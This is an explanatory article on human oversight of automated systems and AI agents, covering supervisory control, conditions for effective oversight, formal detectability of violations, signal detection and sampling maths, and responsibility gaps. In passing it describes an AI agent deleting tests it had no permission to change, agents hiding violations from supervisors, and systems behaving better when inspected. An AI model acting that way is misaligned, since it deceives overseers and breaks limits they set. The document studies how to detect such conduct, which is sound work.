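# Human oversight of highly automated systems and the detection of their constraint violations

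## What it means to supervise a system that runs by itself

Human oversight of a highly automated system means assigning a person, the supervisor, to watch the system and step in when something goes wrong. A highly automated system is a machine or program that senses, decides and acts for long stretches without step-by-step direction. Process plants and aircraft autopilots have long worked this way, and driverless vehicles and AI agents (programs that carry out long computer tasks on their own) now do too. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while the systems are in use.

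Operating a chemical plant from a control room is one of the older jobs that involve supervising an automatic system. Displays show temperatures, pressures and flows, in some plants next to their target values, and an alarm sounds when a reading strays too far. Automatic controllers work the valves. The operator decides whether the readings look right and, if they do not, whether to change a target, call someone more experienced, switch to manual control or shut the process down. Bainbridge (1983) mentions in *Ironies of Automation* that people who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over from the automatic controllers in an emergency does not have that time. In nuclear power plants, according to Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, electronics rather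 than operators trigger the emergency coolant injection in extreme conditions, while people take the follow-up actions and manage the less threatening failures themselves.

In a newer version of the job, a person supervises a fleet of driverless vehicles remotely. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), a report on a research seminar, describes such an arrangement. The supervisor does other work until a vehicle sends a request, and can then pick a different route, alert a task force or put the vehicle into a safe state. The vehicle makes time-critical decisions itself. The plant operator can check the process when nothing seems wrong, but the fleet supervisor relies on the vehicles to report problems, and a vehicle that has misread a situation may not send a request.

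### Breaking a rule and failing at the task

A constraint is a rule or limit the system must obey while it does its task, such as a legal duty, a safety distance or a restriction on which files a program may open. A constraint violation is any action or state that breaks a constraint, whether or not harm follows, as when a lorry runs a red light at an empty crossing.

Violating a constraint differs from failing at the task, and a system can do either without the other. A delivery vehicle that speeds and arrives on time has completed its task but broken a rule. If it pulls over in fog and never arrives, it has failed at the task without breaking any rules. Someone who judges the vehicle only by its deliveries will notice the missing parcel but not the speeding. Similarly, an AI agent told to make a program pass its tests could succeed by deleting tests it had no permission to change.

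Something similar happened on a national scale in Australia, where the government ran an automated scheme called Robodebt between 2016 and 2019. It compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported and often issued debt notices where the two differed. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU institutions' data protection authority (EDPS), many employees who were supposed to validate the notices processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets favoured volume over accuracy. The scheme issued many notices but sacrificed fairness and legality to do so.

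A silent violation is one that produces no alarm, failed check or other visible sign. An automatic controller can cause one even when it is working correctly. Bainbridge pointed out that a controller counteracts changes in the variables it governs, and so can "camouflage" a failure until the trend is beyond control. If a tank leaks, for example, the controller opens the inlet valve to keep the level on target, and the operator sees a normal level while the contents run into the ground in breach of the plant's permit. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously" and that they should also monitor the variables for unusual movement.

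Detectability is how well, and how soon, an observer can tell a violation from permitted behaviour with the information available. The detection delay is the time between the violation and its detection by a person or system. In the leak example, the delay depends almost entirely on whether the display shows the position of the inlet valve, and hardly at all on how closely the operator watches the level.

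A supervisor who recognises the violation may still be unable to stop it. Supervisors have limited control when they lack some of the information, time, authority or means needed to change what the system does. This is true of most real supervisors to some degree, including the two above.

### Supervisory control

Well before driverless cars, Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues called this kind of work supervisory control, by analogy with an office in which a manager gives general directives and staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In the strict sense that Sheridan and Hennessy give, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop by measuring the process, acting on it and measuring again without waiting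 for anyone. Their simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing.

*Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) depicts supervisory control as two loops. In the upper loop, the person exchanges commands and reports with a computer built for human use. In the lower loop, one or more other computers run the physical task, and a single station may coordinate many of them. The supervisor sees and acts only through these computers, so any report of a violation comes through them too, possibly through the same ones that caused it.

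The supervisor's work runs in a cycle. Sheridan and Hennessy list five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it with small adjustments, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. Supervisors make adjustments at short intervals, return from intervening to instructing at longer ones, and apply lessons to planning more slowly still. Sheridan adds a separate function between monitoring and intervening, which is discovering that the system has failed or finished. This distinction is useful here because a person can monitor faithfully for hours without discovering anything.

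Sheridan and Hennessy thought that these systems were too complex and acted too independently for one supervisor to be aware of all events at once, and that even a person with all the information might be unable to weigh it. They wanted designs that show only what a decision requires, present it understandably, flag conditions that need attention and suggest what to do. This is sensible, but the designer has to know in advance which conditions to flag, so a violation that nobody foresaw will not be flagged.

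They also observed that an operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. Distrustful operators lose time checking low-level functions. Some novices instead hand a task to the computer even when readily available evidence shows that they would do it better and faster themselves. Later researchers use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself.

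### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Policy documents usually describe the supervisor's position with one of three phrases, whose meanings vary between documents. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, traced "human in the loop" to control engineering in the 1950s; the earliest distinct printed use they found was in a 1958 report by the US Naval Research Laboratory. Engineers working on missile fire control treated the human in that loop as a component, and wanted the person's contribution to be, wherever practicable, no more complex than that of a simple amplifier. "Human on the loop" appeared in print around 2000, and "human in command" entered AI policy in 2019 through an expert group of the European Commission.

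That group defines a human in the loop as someone who can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, and a human on the loop as someone who can intervene during its design and monitor its operation. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity, including its economic, social and legal effects, and decides when and how to use it. In its guide to human oversight, AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, instead distinguishes the first two roles by timing. A person in the loop validates each action beforehand, while a person on the loop reviews actions afterwards and can reverse them. In the same guide, a person in command bears ultimate responsibility. DiNapoli (2026), writing about the US Department of Defense in *The End of the Loop*, takes "in the loop" to mean some degree of direct involvement and "on the loop" to mean oversight.

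Because of these differences, two agencies could both require a human on the loop, and one would get a person who can halt an action in progress while the other got a person who reviews the previous day's decisions. The terms are clearest when separated by what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the system waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it goes ahead unless someone intervenes, so every violation the supervisor misses takes effect. A human in command decides whether, where and on what terms to use the system, and may never see an individual action.

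AESIA usually recommends the in-the-loop arrangement for high-risk uses, but acknowledges that the volume of actions often makes it impossible. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) states that the less oversight a person can exercise, the more testing and the stricter governance the system needs.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in 1983 that automation can worsen the problems with human operators that designers hoped to eliminate. In her account, designers regard people as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection for which few designers have planned any support. The operator's job is then mostly to monitor the automatic system and take over in abnormal conditions.

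Operators need manual skills to take over from an automated system, and these skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, whereas a beginner makes it swing around the target. An expert who has only watched the process for years may perform like a beginner again, and such a person also finds it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Knowledge of the process also fades, since people best recall what they use often and learn it properly only by acting and seeing the result. Yet manual control is needed when something is wrong, so the operator who takes over has to be more skilled and less loaded than average. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

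Monitoring a system that runs by itself is also hard. Citing Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. Alarms are therefore needed to detect problems, but someone still has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring the operator to keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

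The last step in the argument concerns knowledge more than attention. The plant uses a computer because the computer decides faster than a person, considers more dimensions and applies more exact criteria. A person therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can at most judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since it is unclear on what basis the person should judge if the reason for automating was that human judgement was not good enough.

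Bainbridge offered remedies, most of which involve a trade-off. Where a shutdown does little harm, the system should shut itself down. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or else practise on simulators. Displays wired directly to the process could show the main information, so that the operator has a source independent of the computer. If a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even where this is less efficient.

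The paper is five pages of reasoning supported by scattered studies, and it measures none of these effects itself. Its argument also applies more to some jobs than others. Bainbridge granted that a plant with frequent alarms gives its operators plenty of practice, so the argument applies most strongly to the most reliable systems, which may need the greatest investment in training. The loss of manual skill matters less for a fleet supervisor who chooses routes and never steers. The difficulty of checking a faster and better-informed machine still applies, and is probably greater with an AI agent that produces a day's work in an hour.

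### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), describes what supervisors need to succeed, whereas Bainbridge explained why they fail. The group, which included computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers, took the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and concluded that a supervisor is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

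Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button; for a program that ranks university applicants, the power to disregard the ranking may be enough. An observer has no causal power, and neither does someone with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. The EDPS describes a similar case from Poland, where an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories of support between 2014 and 2019. Advisers had formal authority to override the algorithm, but some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In the United Kingdom in 2020, when an algorithm gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, the exam regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm worked in practice.

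Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, which risk is developing and which action would reduce it. The knowledge need not be perfect. On the Boeing 737 MAX, automatic software sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly. Pilots with inadequate training and little insight into the software hesitated or struggled to override it, even though they had the controls in their hands. The EDPS counts this among the contributors to the two fatal crashes of 2018 and 2019.

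Self-control means that a person can decide on any available course of action and carry it out. A worker who hits the stop button by reflex still has self-control, but someone who is severely short of sleep does not. Sterz and colleagues say that a person watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles also lacks it if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. On this view, Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention is a defect of the job, and telling the supervisor to concentrate will not fix it.

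Finally, fitting intentions means that the person wants to reduce the risks, with due regard for everyone the system affects. A racist who oversees university admissions could use the post's powers to make outcomes worse. More ordinary cases involve conflicting roles, as when a personnel manager must both guard against unfair rankings and invite only the candidates who look strongest. The EDPS treats Robodebt as a problem of intentions because the staff in theory had the power and understanding to stop wrong notices, but their targets discouraged them from doing so.

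A supervisor has limited control when one or more of these conditions is missing. A supervisor without the right information lacks epistemic access, and one without authority or working controls lacks causal power. Too little time can remove both, since a few seconds may not be enough to understand a warning and a split second may not be enough to press the button. Fixing one gap can also create another. Sterz and colleagues note that requiring supervisors to justify their decisions may make them more attentive, but if every override means filing a report, they may let bad outputs stand.

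The account has an acknowledged limitation. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and words such as "sufficient" leave the threshold to the context, so the four conditions are more useful for diagnosing a failed arrangement than for certifying a sound one. The account also holds that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. A supervisor who lacks one of them is not responsible, so there may be harms for which no one meets the conditions, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

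### How researchers study supervisors

Signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer can separate signals from noise, can be used to calculate limits on a supervisor's ability to detect violations. These limits hold however diligent the supervisor is, provided the theory's assumptions fit the job. Researchers need observation to find out how close people come to them. Sheridan and Hennessy compared the options in 1984. Small laboratory tasks allow tight control but may leave out conditions that matter in a real plant. Large simulations let researchers force failures to happen, but the equipment and training are expensive. Real operations are the most relevant and allow the least control. Sheridan and Hennessy recommended moving back and forth along this range and insisted on experienced participants, who are hard to find when the system under study is new.

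Tests of a display or monitor can show whether it improves performance on the violations the testers chose to plant. Crash investigations and incident reports show what went wrong in actual service, often in detail, but they cannot give the rate of violations unless someone also counts the uneventful hours. Court rulings and surveys of blame show whom people hold responsible, who may not be whoever could have prevented the harm. Records of failure are also biased because people report some kinds of error more readily than others, as Bainbridge noticed in data on designers' errors. These records also omit any silent violation that nobody has found.

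## When a violation can be detected: formal results and calculations

Some silent violations stay hidden however well trained or attentive the observer is. Engineers can identify these cases by modeling the machine as a discrete event system, which changes through separate events such as "valve opens" or "robot enters aisle", and sorting the events into those an observer can see and those that stay hidden. In 1995 Meera Sampath and colleagues used such models to define diagnosability. A fault is diagnosable if an observer who knows everything the system could do can always infer the fault from the visible events within a bounded number of further events.

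### Two runs that look the same

Suppose a warehouse robot carries parcels and must keep out of aisle 7, where people work. On a permitted run, it picks up a parcel, drives along aisle 6 and drops the parcel off. On a violating run, it takes aisle 7 instead. The supervisor's log records only pick-ups and drop-offs, so both runs appear as "pick-up, drop-off". The supervisor therefore has to make the same decision for both, and will either raise a false alarm on the permitted run or miss the violation. A more careful supervisor, or a computer with the same log, would do no better.

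One sensor at the entrance to aisle 7 is enough to distinguish the runs. The violating run now appears as "pick-up, aisle 7, drop-off", a sequence no permitted run can produce, so the supervisor can infer the violation as soon as the reading arrives. If the warehouse collects its sensor data only at night, the violation is still diagnosable, but the detection delay may be most of a day.

Sometimes the existing record is enough to detect a violation. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes from Université Paris-Saclay, gives an example in which a hidden error leaves one step blank where a normal run always shows something. An observer who counts the steps will notice the gap. In the warehouse, time stamps might also reveal a violation if aisle 7 is a shortcut and violating runs finish early.

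Bollig writes diagnosability as a formula in a logic of time and knowledge:

G(φ → F K P φ)

Here φ is the fault, G means "at every moment", F "at some later moment", K "the observer knows" and P "at some moment in the past". The formula means that whenever the fault occurs, the observer will eventually know that it has occurred. This version is weaker than the 1995 definition because it sets no limit on the delay. One of Bollig's example systems always gives a visible signal after an error, but may first go through any number of ordinary-looking steps. The observer is certain to find out, but for any given delay, some run of the system exceeds it. Such a guarantee is enough for an inquiry after the event but is of little use to a supervisor who has to prevent harm.

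Designers sometimes want the opposite property, which computer scientists call opacity. It means the observer never knows that a secret event has taken place. Hospitals and banks need it to keep private data from outsiders, but the same design can hide violations from a supervisor. For example, if the people who watch an AI agent are not allowed to see the contents of customers' files, they cannot tell whether the agent copied something into the wrong file unless the operator gives them some other sign of it.

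### The valve light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to let off pressure, as it should, but then failed to close, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the indicator light in the control room showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators thought it meant that the valve had closed, and the leak went on for more than two hours. The light had been installed after the valve stuck open a year earlier.

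The light responded only to the signal, so it showed the same thing whether the valve closed or stuck, just as both runs of the warehouse robot produced the same log entry. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island incident summary* lists the missing position indicator among the root causes and adds that a "command to close" signal "is not an adequate proxy". A switch on the valve itself would have distinguished the two cases.

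The accident is not a pure example of an undiagnosable fault, because the commission also found that the operators did not heed other indications that the valve was open. An ideal observer who could see the whole control panel could probably have worked out what had happened. The light was worse than uninformative because it gave the operators a reason to discount the instruments that were right. Formal diagnosability does not capture this effect, since it assumes an observer who knows exactly what each signal means.

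### Rules that a finite record can break

Diagnosability concerns a particular event, whereas monitorability concerns whether anyone who has watched a system for a finite time can say for certain that it has kept or broken a whole rule. The theory treats the system as running forever, so any record covers only the beginning of a run.

If a vehicle must never exceed 30 km/h in the yard and its record contains a reading of 34 km/h, nothing it does later can undo the violation. Computer scientists call such a record a bad prefix, and they call a rule a safety property if every possible violation of it has one. In this technical sense, "safety" covers any rule of the form "never X", including a ban on opening certain files. According to *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010), a monitor can detect every violation of a safety property after finitely many observations.

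Promises that something will eventually happen are different, because a single entry in the record can prove them kept but no finite record can prove them broken. If the rule is "the robot will eventually return this tool" and the tool has been missing for a year, the robot may still return it tomorrow. For some rules, a finite record can prove neither compliance nor violation. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) discusses one that requires an event to happen infinitely often. Whatever the record shows so far, the event may keep recurring forever or never occur again.

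*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) formalizes the distinction in two definitions and a theorem. A rule is "bad monitorable" if at least one finite record would prove it broken, or if nothing could ever break it. It is "good monitorable" if at least one finite record would prove it kept, or if nothing could ever satisfy it. All safety properties are bad monitorable, and all guarantee properties are good monitorable. A guarantee property is a rule, such as "return this tool", that some finite record confirms whenever it holds. So if any run satisfies a guarantee, that run begins with a finite record that proves it kept. The result for safety follows by exchanging "kept" and "broken".

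A monitor built on this theory must therefore have three possible outputs: kept, broken and undecided. Bollig defines them by what the observer knows. The monitor reports "broken" only if every run consistent with the observations so far breaks the rule, and otherwise it may remain undecided forever. This definition also covers the hidden events in the warehouse example. "Never enter aisle 7" is a safety property, but a log without the aisle sensor's data will never record the violation.

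Rule-makers can often remove the difficulty by adding a deadline. "Return every tool within 24 hours" is a safety property, and a tool that has been out for 25 hours proves the breach. Similarly, a supervisor can check compliance with a duty to answer complaints within ten working days, but not with a duty to answer them "in due course".

Some fairness rules have the same weakness as open-ended promises. If a lending system must approve equal shares of two groups of equally qualified applicants in the long run, any imbalance so far could even out later. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) cites work on monitoring statistical indicators of this sort over infinite runs. In practice, an auditor will choose a period, such as a quarter, and a largest acceptable gap. The auditor can then test the rule on finite data, but a fair system can fail the test by chance, and an unfair one can pass.

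### Signal detection theory

Suppose the aisle sensor in the warehouse example is out of order and the supervisor has only the time stamps. Permitted runs take 120 seconds on average, and violating runs, which use the shortcut, take 100. The standard deviation is 10 seconds for both. A run of 108 seconds could be either kind. A run's duration is therefore evidence but not proof, and the supervisor must decide how short a run has to be to merit a report.

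Signal detection theory describes the supervisor's performance with two numbers, sensitivity (d') and the response criterion (c). The basic version of the theory assumes that both kinds of case follow a normal distribution with the same spread. For that version, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity as the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. In the warehouse, the averages are 20 seconds apart and the standard deviation is 10 seconds, so d' is 2. The response criterion is how much evidence the supervisor requires before making a report.

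Researchers can seldom measure the evidence inside a person's head, so they work backwards from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of violations the person reports, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of permitted actions the person reports by mistake. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a rate into standard deviations of the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A supervisor who reports every run shorter than 110 seconds catches 84% of violations and wrongly reports 16% of permitted runs, which gives d' = 2 and c = 0. One who waits for runs shorter than 100 seconds catches only 50% but makes false reports on about 2%. For that supervisor d' is still 2, and c has risen to 1. The stricter supervisor is no worse at telling the runs apart and simply asks for more evidence. If two kinds of run look identical, d' is zero,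 and the only way to catch more violations is to raise more false alarms in the same proportion.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. They argue that oversight depends on reliable detection of errors, by which they mean both inaccurate and unfair outputs. Some factors in the task, the system or the person affect the overseer's sensitivity, and others affect the tendency to report errors. This distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because a new sensor can raise sensitivity (d'), whereas warning overseers to be more suspicious may lower their criterion for reporting but gives them no better evidence.

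Inaccuracy is easier to handle than unfairness, because whether an output was wrong is a matter of fact. Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that someone has to choose a standard before unfairness can be judged. If a hiring program ranks equally qualified men and women alike but shortlists more men because more of them applied, a supervisor's report of unfairness is a hit under a standard of equal numbers and a false alarm under a standard of equal treatment. Two supervisors could disagree on every case and each have perfect sensitivity by their own standard.

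An experiment with word puzzles shows that overall accuracy can miss a change in how much evidence people require. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some had no help, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with AI support but got no recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion c did. People who saw recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence, with c lower by 0.19 to 0.34 than in the group without help, while those who explored the evidence stayed close to that group. Benk and Miller add that experts are as susceptible as novices, but they recruited lay participants online, so "expert" can only mean someone who knew more about such puzzles. Participants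 were also looking for themes rather than AI errors, so the size of the shift may not carry over to supervisors.

### When violations are rare

When violations are rare, even a supervisor with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% raises mostly false alarms. By the formulas above, this supervisor has a d' of 2.93 and a c of 0.18. Suppose a system takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are violations. The supervisor catches 9 of the violations but also raises alarms on 5% of the 9,990 permitted actions, or about 500. Only 9 of the roughly 509 alarms, or 1.8%, are real. At two minutes per alarm, reviewing them all takes about 17 hours.

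The base rate, meaning the share of all actions that are violations, produces this result. If p is the base rate, the share of alarms that are real is

pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

and when p is one in a thousand, even a small F outweighs everything else. If one action in ten were a violation, the same supervisor's alarms would be right two times out of three.

Only one violation remains among the roughly 9,500 actions that raised no alarm, compared with one in a thousand before the check. But a supervisor would find this success hard to notice, because 98 out of every 100 alarms are false. Accuracy is also a poor measure of the supervisor's performance, since a supervisor who reported nothing would classify about 99.9% of the actions correctly, compared with about 95% for a diligent one.

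Requiring more evidence reduces false alarms but increases misses. In the table, d' stays at 2.93 and only the criterion changes, again for 10,000 actions with 10 violations.

| Criterion (c) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Violations caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.62 | 98% | 20% | 9.8 | 1,998 | 0.5% |
| 0.18 | 90% | 5% | 9.0 | 500 | 1.8% |
| 0.79 | 75% | 1.2% | 7.5 | 122 | 5.8% |
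| 1.63 | 43% | 0.1% | 4.3 | 10 | 30% |

Which row is best depends on what the errors cost. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the standard formula for the best threshold. They are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, and they treat the checking of AI output as a detection task. In the terms used here, the formula is

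β* = [(1 − p) / p] × [(value of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

The threshold β* is a likelihood ratio. The evidence must be at least β* times as likely under a violation as under permitted behaviour for a report to be worthwhile. With 10 violations in 10,000 actions, the first bracket is 999. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and correct decisions carry no extra value, β* is about 10. For normal distributions with equal spread, c equals the natural logarithm of β divided by d', which gives 0.79, the third row of the table. A supervisor who applied this threshold perfectly would still miss a quarter of the violations, so a missed violation alone is not enough to conclude that the supervisor was careless.

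Only better evidence lowers both error rates at once. For half of all alarms to be real at the same 90% hit rate, the supervisor would need a false-alarm rate below 0.1% and a d' of about 4.4. Few people reach that d' on a difficult judgement. This is one reason to leave clear-cut rules to a runtime monitor, which is software that checks a running system against a written constraint.

Rare violations also make a supervisor's skill hard to measure. If a test contains five violations and the person catches all five, the hit rate is 100%, so z is infinite and d' is undefined. Peh and colleagues use a common correction that adds half a case to the hits and a whole case to the total, so five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. They also score false alarms, because someone who suspects everything would do well on a test that counts only hits. In their scheme, a person raises a false alarm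 by halting or refusing an action that breaks no written rule, and should instead take the doubt to whoever has the authority to decide.

### Checking a sample

Where nobody can look at every action, supervisors often check some at random. If violations occur independently at a rate p and the checker recognises each one on sight, the chance of meeting at least one in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one action in 1,000 is a violation, a checker needs to review 2,995 actions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. Dividing 3 by the violation rate gives a close estimate of 3,000 checks, which take 50 hours at one minute each. A checker who recognises only nine violations in ten needs about 3,330 checks. If 10,000 actions include 10 violations, an office that reviews 1% of the actions has less than a one-in-ten chance of finding any.

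By the same formula, n checks without a violation give 95% confidence only that the true violation rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 1% for 300 checks. Peh and colleagues met the same problem when they tried to show that an AI model could not pass their test questions by itself. They ran the model five times on each question and acknowledge that five failures establish only that its success rate is below 45%.

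Sampling can estimate how often a system breaks a rule, but it does not stop violations outside the sample, and those inside it are usually over before the checker reaches them. The calculations also assume that the sample is random and that violations occur independently of one another. If a software update causes ten violations in one afternoon, a checker who samples only mornings will miss them all, even with a large sample.

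### Detecting it in time

A supervisor can prevent harm only if

detection delay + response time < time to harm

The response time includes the decision, the action and the wait for the action to take effect. Suppose a car drives itself at 108 km/h (30 metres per second) towards an obstacle 150 metres away. If it can slow by 6 metres per second every second, it needs 75 metres to stop, so someone has to apply the brakes within 2.5 seconds. A supervisor who notices the danger after one second and brakes one second later stops the car with 15 metres to spare. If the supervisor notices after two seconds and brakes one second later, the car hits the obstacle at about 48 km/h, even though the supervisor correctly identified the danger.

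In slower processes, how often checks are made may matter more than how quickly people react. If a tank leaks 50 litres a minute into a stream that suffers damage once 3,000 litres have reached it, the damage begins after an hour. An operator who inspects the tank every hour and needs 10 minutes to isolate it will stop a leak after 40 minutes on average. But a leak that starts just after an inspection will run for 70 minutes, and about one leak in six will cause damage. With half-hourly inspections, no leak will run for more than 40 minutes.

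For software, the time to harm can be very short or almost unlimited, depending on how the operator configures the system. An AI agent that deletes 20 records a second will empty a database of 10,000 in just over eight minutes, and a supervisor who reads the log every 15 minutes will look at most once in that time. A cap of one deletion per second extends the time to nearly three hours. A backup may remove the deadline altogether by making the deletion reversible, but it would not help if the agent had sent the records to an outsider.

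Waiting for more evidence improves sensitivity but takes time. If each look at a system gives independent evidence with a d' of 1, the average of nine looks has a d' of 3, because sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of looks. With two seconds between looks, the supervisor has nine looks after 16 seconds, which is soon enough for the tank but far too slow for the car. A supervisor with little time must therefore accept many false alarms or many misses. The designer can ease this tradeoff only by providing clearer evidence or more time before harm occurs.

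### From available information to a correct reading

Formal models of this kind tend to treat the observer as a single step that takes in information and produces a verdict. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides that step into three conditions for successful monitoring. The relevant cues must be accessible to the supervisor in time (availability), and the supervisor must notice them (detection) and understand what they imply about the risk (interpretation). Intervention further requires that the supervisor be able to act and that a workable intervention exist in the situation. The framework grew out of the 2025 research seminar whose report described the fleet supervisor. Sterz and colleagues had grouped most of the monitoring side under epistemic access.

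The control room at Three Mile Island failed on all three monitoring conditions. No instrument reported the valve's position directly, so that cue was unavailable. Other cues existed, but the President's Commission found that some key indicators were where the operators could not see them, and that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes with no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The panel showed the pressure and temperature of the cooling water but did not indicate that together these readings meant the water was turning into steam, and the operators did not draw that conclusion themselves. A position switch on the valve would have fixed only the first of these problems.

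Gaube and colleagues also separate real-time oversight of single outputs from slower oversight of the whole system, in which developers look for trends over days or weeks, and from a compliance layer that enforces laws and contracts. The slower oversight suits violations that no single action reveals, such as unequal treatment of two groups. They tried the framework as a template in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the work to the other. They tested whether the template was usable but did not measure whether overseers who use it catch more errors.

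The framework's conditions are looser than the formulas, but they cover things the formulas assume away. The observer in a diagnosability proof has a correct model of the system, remembers every observation and draws every valid inference at once. Engineers can list most of the ways a valve may stick, but nobody can list everything an AI agent with access to a computer might do, so proving that the agent's violations are detectable will usually be infeasible. Proving that some violation is undetectable is much easier, because it requires only two runs with the same record, only one of which breaks the rule. The result then holds for any observer who has only that record.

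Signal detection theory assumes less, but it usually treats d' and c as fixed for a given person and task, whereas supervisors tire, learn and lose interest when nothing happens for hours. Applying it also requires someone to say afterwards which actions were violations, which nobody knows when a violation is silent. The sampling formula assumes that the violation rate does not depend on who is watching. If a system, or the staff who run it, behave better on days when an inspector is present, 3,000 clean checks on those days give no information about other days.

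## What a supervisor with limited control is responsible for: philosophical and quantitative accounts

Suppose the warehouse robot plans its own routes by trial and error and has learned that aisle 7, where people work, is the quickest way through. It uses the aisle for three weeks. The supervisor has a stop button, but the log still lists only pick-ups and drop-offs, because the site manager rejected a sensor at the aisle entrance to save money. Then the robot runs over a worker's foot. The supervisor's job description includes making sure robots keep to their permitted aisles.

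Whether the supervisor is responsible depends on the kind of responsibility, and Douer and Meyer (2018) distinguish four kinds in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a post, and the supervisor clearly has it. Causal responsibility is what the person contributed to the outcome. Moral responsibility concerns whether blame is fair, and legal responsibility concerns whether a court can impose a penalty or damages. A firm may have to pay damages even if nobody in it deserves blame.

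A supervisor's role responsibility and causal responsibility often differ in automated systems. Douer and Meyer give three reasons. The supervisor may lack the authority to do the job, the system's design may prevent them from using that authority, or chance may leave them with little effect on what happens even when they are free to act and well equipped.

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) divides moral responsibility into accountability, answerability and attributability. Someone is accountable if blame or praise is appropriate, and answerable if they can explain what happened. An act is attributable to them if it reflects their values. The warehouse supervisor is answerable for how they read the log, but the manager, who is answerable for the missing sensor, is a better candidate for blame.

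### Matthias's responsibility gap

The philosophical debate began with Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, who argued that for some actions of learning machines nobody is justly responsible. The argument has five premises:

1. A person is justly responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts, been free to decide and had a suitable alternative.
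2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do. The operator is responsible while the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, so the manufacturer can no longer predict its particular actions.
4. The operator often cannot supervise it either, because it has more information than the operator or handles too many variables too quickly.
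5. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

It follows that a growing number of harmful actions will have nobody who controlled them well enough to be responsible.

Matthias illustrates the second premise with a candle. If someone uses a candle properly and burns the house down, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The third premise rests on how machines learn. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. Its manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but cannot rule out any particular bad decision along the way. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so Matthias regards them as a condition of learning rather than a product flaw.

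The fourth premise matters most for silent violations. Matthias notes that an autonomous agent acts out of its creator's sight, and that the creator may not learn of a fault until much later. In the warehouse, neither the programmer nor the supervisor knew about aisle 7 for three weeks, so by the first premise neither controlled what the robot did there.

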